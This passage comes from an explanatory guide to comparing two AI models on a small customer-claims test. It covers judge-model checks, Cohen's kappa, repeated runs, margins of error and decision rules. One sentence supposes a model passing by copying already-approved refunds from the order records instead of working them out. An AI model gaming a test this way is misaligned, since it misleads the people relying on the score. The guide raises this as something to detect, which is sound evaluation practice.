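A program can check the decision and the amount. For the replies, the manager has a judge model answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply states the correct deadline. Anthropic suggests asking about each quality in a separate request and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information.

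The manager removes the model names, shuffles the replies, and has two people separately grade 30 from each model. Raw agreement between graders can look better than it is, so she also calculates Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In an example from Jarmak, two graders each pass 90 of 100 outputs and agree on 90 of them. Two graders who each passed 90% of outputs at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is only 0.44. Each grader failed ten outputs, but only five of these were failed by both.

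The manager should then compare the judge's verdicts with the people's, separately for each model. Suppose the judge agrees with them on 29 of A's 30 replies but only 24 of B's 30, and wrongly fails the other six because B puts the claim number at the end of the letter. The overall agreement of 88% would not reveal this bias against B. The manager rewrites the question about claim numbers and checks the judge again on fresh replies.

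Testing for rare errors requires a larger or more targeted sample. Jarmak gives the example of 1,000 outputs, 20 of which have serious defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two of those, so if the judge missed one, its measured detection rate would fall by half. Adding outputs that look suspicious gives a better estimate, provided the tester gives them less weight when calculating overall rates.

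### Run one model under two labels

The manager can measure the gap her test produces between two identical models. She runs A again on all 40 claims under the label "C", in the time slots planned for B, and compares the results with A's original results for the same wording. This takes 40 extra runs.

Assuming the amounts of noise described below for the main test, A and its copy will usually differ by about two claims by chance, and by six or more about one time in twenty. A larger gap suggests that the setup treats the two labels differently. For example, the server may be slower in B's time slots, or one run may leave files behind for the next.

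Jarmak cites Reimers and Gurevych (2018), who took one score from each of two identical language-processing systems and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. It was significant in up to 26% of comparisons, though their threshold should have allowed about 5%. The test correctly described the two scores, but one score per system couldn't show how much each system's scores varied.

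Comparing model A with a copy of itself can't reveal a bias that depends on what the models write. For example, a judge that marks down model B's style will still treat A and its copy alike.

### Read the outputs and drop each task in turn

Suppose B succeeds in 136 of its 200 runs and A in 104, or 68% to 52%. B leads by 16 points.

The manager doesn't accept this score until she has read some of the outputs behind it. Anthropic has the same rule for its own tests, and a case Arize describes shows why. Most of a new model's lead disappeared after a harness repair. There are 160 failures, too many to read closely, so she has an agent sort them by cause and then reads 20 from each model herself. Khan recommends this kind of sorting because one broken tool can cause failures on many tasks.

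She also reads ten successes from each model, because a model can pass without doing the work. For example, if the order records still contained the refunds her staff approved, a model could copy them. The model that read the records more thoroughly would then win by finding the answers rather than working them out, and she would have to delete the approved refunds from the records and run the test again.

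The next check is whether one task decides the result. Jarmak compared two configurations of an agent on five tasks, and one led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. It led by 0.300 on a single task and was slightly behind on the other four taken together. Jarmak then ran each configuration three times, and the lead shrank to 0.0035, with no difference on the task that had produced it.

In the manager's test, each claim can contribute at most 2.5 points to the gap. If she drops the claim that favours B most, B's lead falls from 16 points to about 14 at worst. No single claim explains the lead, but dropping one could bring it below the 15 points she needs. She should also try dropping whole groups, such as all the claims about one sofa, because B may be better only on claims about sofas.

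### What the repeated runs gain

Averaging five runs of each claim reduces the prediction noise and leaves the data noise alone. At a success rate of about 60%, Wang's rule puts the total variance of the difference between two models at 0.24 per task, with one run each. Suppose that data noise is half as large as prediction noise when both are expressed as standard errors. Its variance is then a quarter as large, which splits the total into 0.048 and 0.192. With K runs of each of 40 tasks:

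margin = 1.96 × √( (0.048 + 0.192/K) / 40 )

| Design | Runs per model | 95% margin on the gap | Chance of detecting a true 15-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, one run each | 40 | 15 points | 49% |
| 40 tasks, five runs each | 200 | 9 points | 90% |
| 40 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 7 points | 99% |
| 200 tasks, one run each | 200 | 7 points | 99% |

Running each claim five times would usually reveal a 15-point gap that the test would otherwise miss about half the time. Running 200 different claims once each would be better for the same total number of runs, but someone would have to write and check 160 more correct answers.

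The split between the two kinds of noise is a guess, though a plausible one for coding problems given Wang's results on HumanEval. If the data noise were instead as large as the prediction noise, five runs would give a margin of 12 points. After the test, the manager can replace the guess with a measurement by subtracting A's average from B's on each claim, taking the standard deviation of the 40 differences, and dividing it by √40. If the standard deviation is 29 points, the standard error is 4.6 and the margin is again about 9, so B's lead is somewhere between 7 and 25 points.

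Miller gives the general formula for planning such a test. To detect a difference of five points instead of 15, the manager would need about 270 claims with five runs each. If she couldn't collect that many, she would know before spending anything that the test was unlikely to detect a difference that small.

### From scores to a decision

The manager wrote her decision rule before the test:

| B's measured lead | Conclusion | Decision |
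|---|---|---|
| 15 points or more | B is better, and the best estimate repays the switch | Switch, unless a serious failure rules B out |
| 9 to 15 points | B is better, but perhaps not by enough | Keep A, or test more claims |
| Within 9 points either way | No difference found | Keep A, unless B's price or speed alone repays the switch |
| More than 9 points behind | A is better | Keep A |

This rule would make her switch less than once in a thousand tests if the models were equally good, and 86% of the time if B were really 20 points better.

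A test that finds no difference can still settle the question. If B had led by five points, its true lead could have been anything from −4 to 14. That whole range is below 15, so she would have known that switching wasn't worthwhile. If she decides to test more claims, she should fix their number in advance. Adding a few at a time and stopping as soon as B is ahead would make B more likely to look better when it isn't.

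A lead of 16 points is just enough to justify switching under the rule. Price hardly matters here. If B costs 12 cents per claim and A costs 4, the shop will pay $16 more a week and save about five hours of work. Speed doesn't matter either if the model prepares the claims overnight, though it might matter more than accuracy for a chatbot that serves waiting customers.

The kind of failure also matters, because an accuracy score counts a wrong charge or refund the same as a harmless mistake. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in a customer-service test reported in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models.

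The manager therefore counts forbidden refunds separately, and counts how many claims each model got right in all five runs. Her staff will read every reply before it goes out, so occasional failures will only take time to fix. If B sent replies without review, she would need much more evidence, because a small test can show that a model is unsafe for a job but can't show that serious errors are rare. Even if B made no serious errors on the 40 claims, it could still make them on up to 7% of all claims.

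### How published guidance compares

Most published guidance supports these steps, but little of it is written for someone choosing between two models on a small budget. Anthropic wrote its guidance for teams that build agents. It calls the advice "field-tested" and supports many of the points with cases from its own work and from customers.

NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations, published the same month, is for technical staff who test AI systems. NIST says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that the draft reflects its experience testing leading models with American companies and continuing research on measurement. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST advises evaluators to write down what they are measuring and how they will use the result, report a margin of error, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. NIST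 also asked for comments on which practices are established and which are only emerging.

In the Princeton comment, researchers ask NIST to put more emphasis on reliability. They ran each task five times and found that newer models had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. They call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

The International Network's guide builds on NIST's draft but covers only existing benchmarks, so it has little on writing new tasks. It also doesn't specify which steps people with limited resources should do first. A newer NIST draft (2026) may help more with writing tasks. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own assessments.

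*smevals* (Willison, 2026) presents a free tool for small tests. A user can have a coding agent read the tool's instructions and build a test. The tool stores runs separately from grades, so a user can fix a faulty grader and regrade the old outputs without paying for new runs. It doesn't prevent users from ranking models on too few tasks, and Willison's own example ranks three models on two haiku prompts.

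The individual pieces of advice have different kinds of support:

| Advice | Main support |
|---|---|
| Run each task several times | Experiments, including Princeton University's and NIST's analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks |
| Compare the models task by task | Statistical theory and Wang's measurements |
| Check the judge model against people | Audits that found biased and inconsistent judges |
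| Tune prompts on separate tasks | Statistical theory, though the recommended split is a rule of thumb |
| Read the outputs | Individual cases, such as CORE-Bench |
| Start with 20 to 50 tasks | Anthropic's experience |
| Do at least three runs | Jarmak's judgement of a workable minimum |
| Wait a couple of weeks after a release before switching | Khan's experience |

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who follow the whole procedure choose better models than people who don't. Advice from experience can still be good. For example, Khan's suggestion to wait fits with Epoch AI's finding that hosting companies make more mistakes with new models.

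### Is this too much work?

The full test would take the manager and her colleagues about 20 hours: ten to choose and check the claims, six for two people to grade 60 replies, and four to read outputs. The 400 runs cost $32. A test this size is reasonable before a switch that takes 60 hours, but far too much for someone choosing a chatbot to help plan a holiday.

A handful of tasks is often enough. Anthropic points out that early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which small samples can detect. If one model succeeds 90% of the time and another 30%, the better one will score higher 97% of the time on five random tasks run once each. If the success rates are 60% and 50%, the better model will score higher only about half the time, and the worse one about a quarter of the time.

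A few tasks can also rule a model out. A model that succeeds on 90% of claims would fail three random ones in a row only once in a thousand times. If a model fails three, and a known good answer to each one passes the test, the model's success rate is almost certainly below 90%. A single run that deletes a customer's record may also be enough to rule a model out.

When two models are nearly equal, choosing the worse one does little harm. The table shows the average number of extra claims that would fail each week if the manager always picked the higher scorer and tossed a coin after a tie. It doesn't include the cost of switching.

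| True gap between the models | One random task, one run | Five random tasks, one run each | 40 random tasks, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 points | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| 60 points | 24 | 2 | 0 |

If the gap between two models is two points, choosing with the full test instead of a single random task prevents about one failed claim a week, which saves ten minutes of work. If the gap is 60 points, five tasks are nearly as good as 40. The full test is most useful for gaps in between, which are large enough to waste hours every week but too small to show up reliably in a few tasks. Since the tester doesn't know the gap in advance, it makes sense to try five random tasks first and stop if one model is clearly unusable.

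Individuals can also run larger tests than this one when they have a specific question. Willison, in *46 posts tagged “evals”*, describes how Dylan Castillo tested whether AI companies were training their models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, Willison's favourite test. Castillo had seven models draw every combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. The models drew pelicans and bicycles no better than the other animals and vehicles, which a single pelican from each model could not have shown.

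### What each design can show

The claims about gaps below apply to models that succeed about 60% of the time. They also assume tasks drawn at random from the real job, the same treatment for both models, and a grader the tester has checked.

| Design | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| One task, one success | The model can do this task at least some of the time |
| One task, many runs per model | One model is more reliable at this task, with this setup |
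| Three to five essential tasks, one run each | A model that fails all of them is unsuitable |
| Tasks the current model has failed | The new model can fix some known weaknesses |
| Ten random tasks, one run each | One model is better, if the gap is over about 30 points |
| 40 random tasks, one run each | One model is better, if the gap is over about 15 points |
| 40 random tasks, five runs each | One model is better, if the gap is over about 9 points |
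| 270 random tasks, five runs each | One model is better, if the gap is over about 4 points |
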